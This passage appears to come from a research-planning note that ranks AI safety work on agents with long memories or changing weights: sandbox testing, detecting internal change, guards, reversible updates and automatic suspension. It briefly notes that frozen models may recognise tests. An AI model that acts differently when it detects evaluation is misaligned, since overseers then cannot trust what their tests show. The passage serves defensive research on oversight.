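Testing agents with long memories comes first because customers already use such agents and the same sandboxes could later be used to test agents whose weights change. Work on detecting internal change ranks above work on guards, even though it takes longer, because it could also help with frozen models that recognise tests.

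The ranking would change if a leading developer announced plans to update its released models' weights next year. Reversible updates and automatic suspension would then move to the top, because basic versions are quick to build and would limit the damage while researchers worked on everything else. Predictors would be no use by then unless someone had already started collecting the data.
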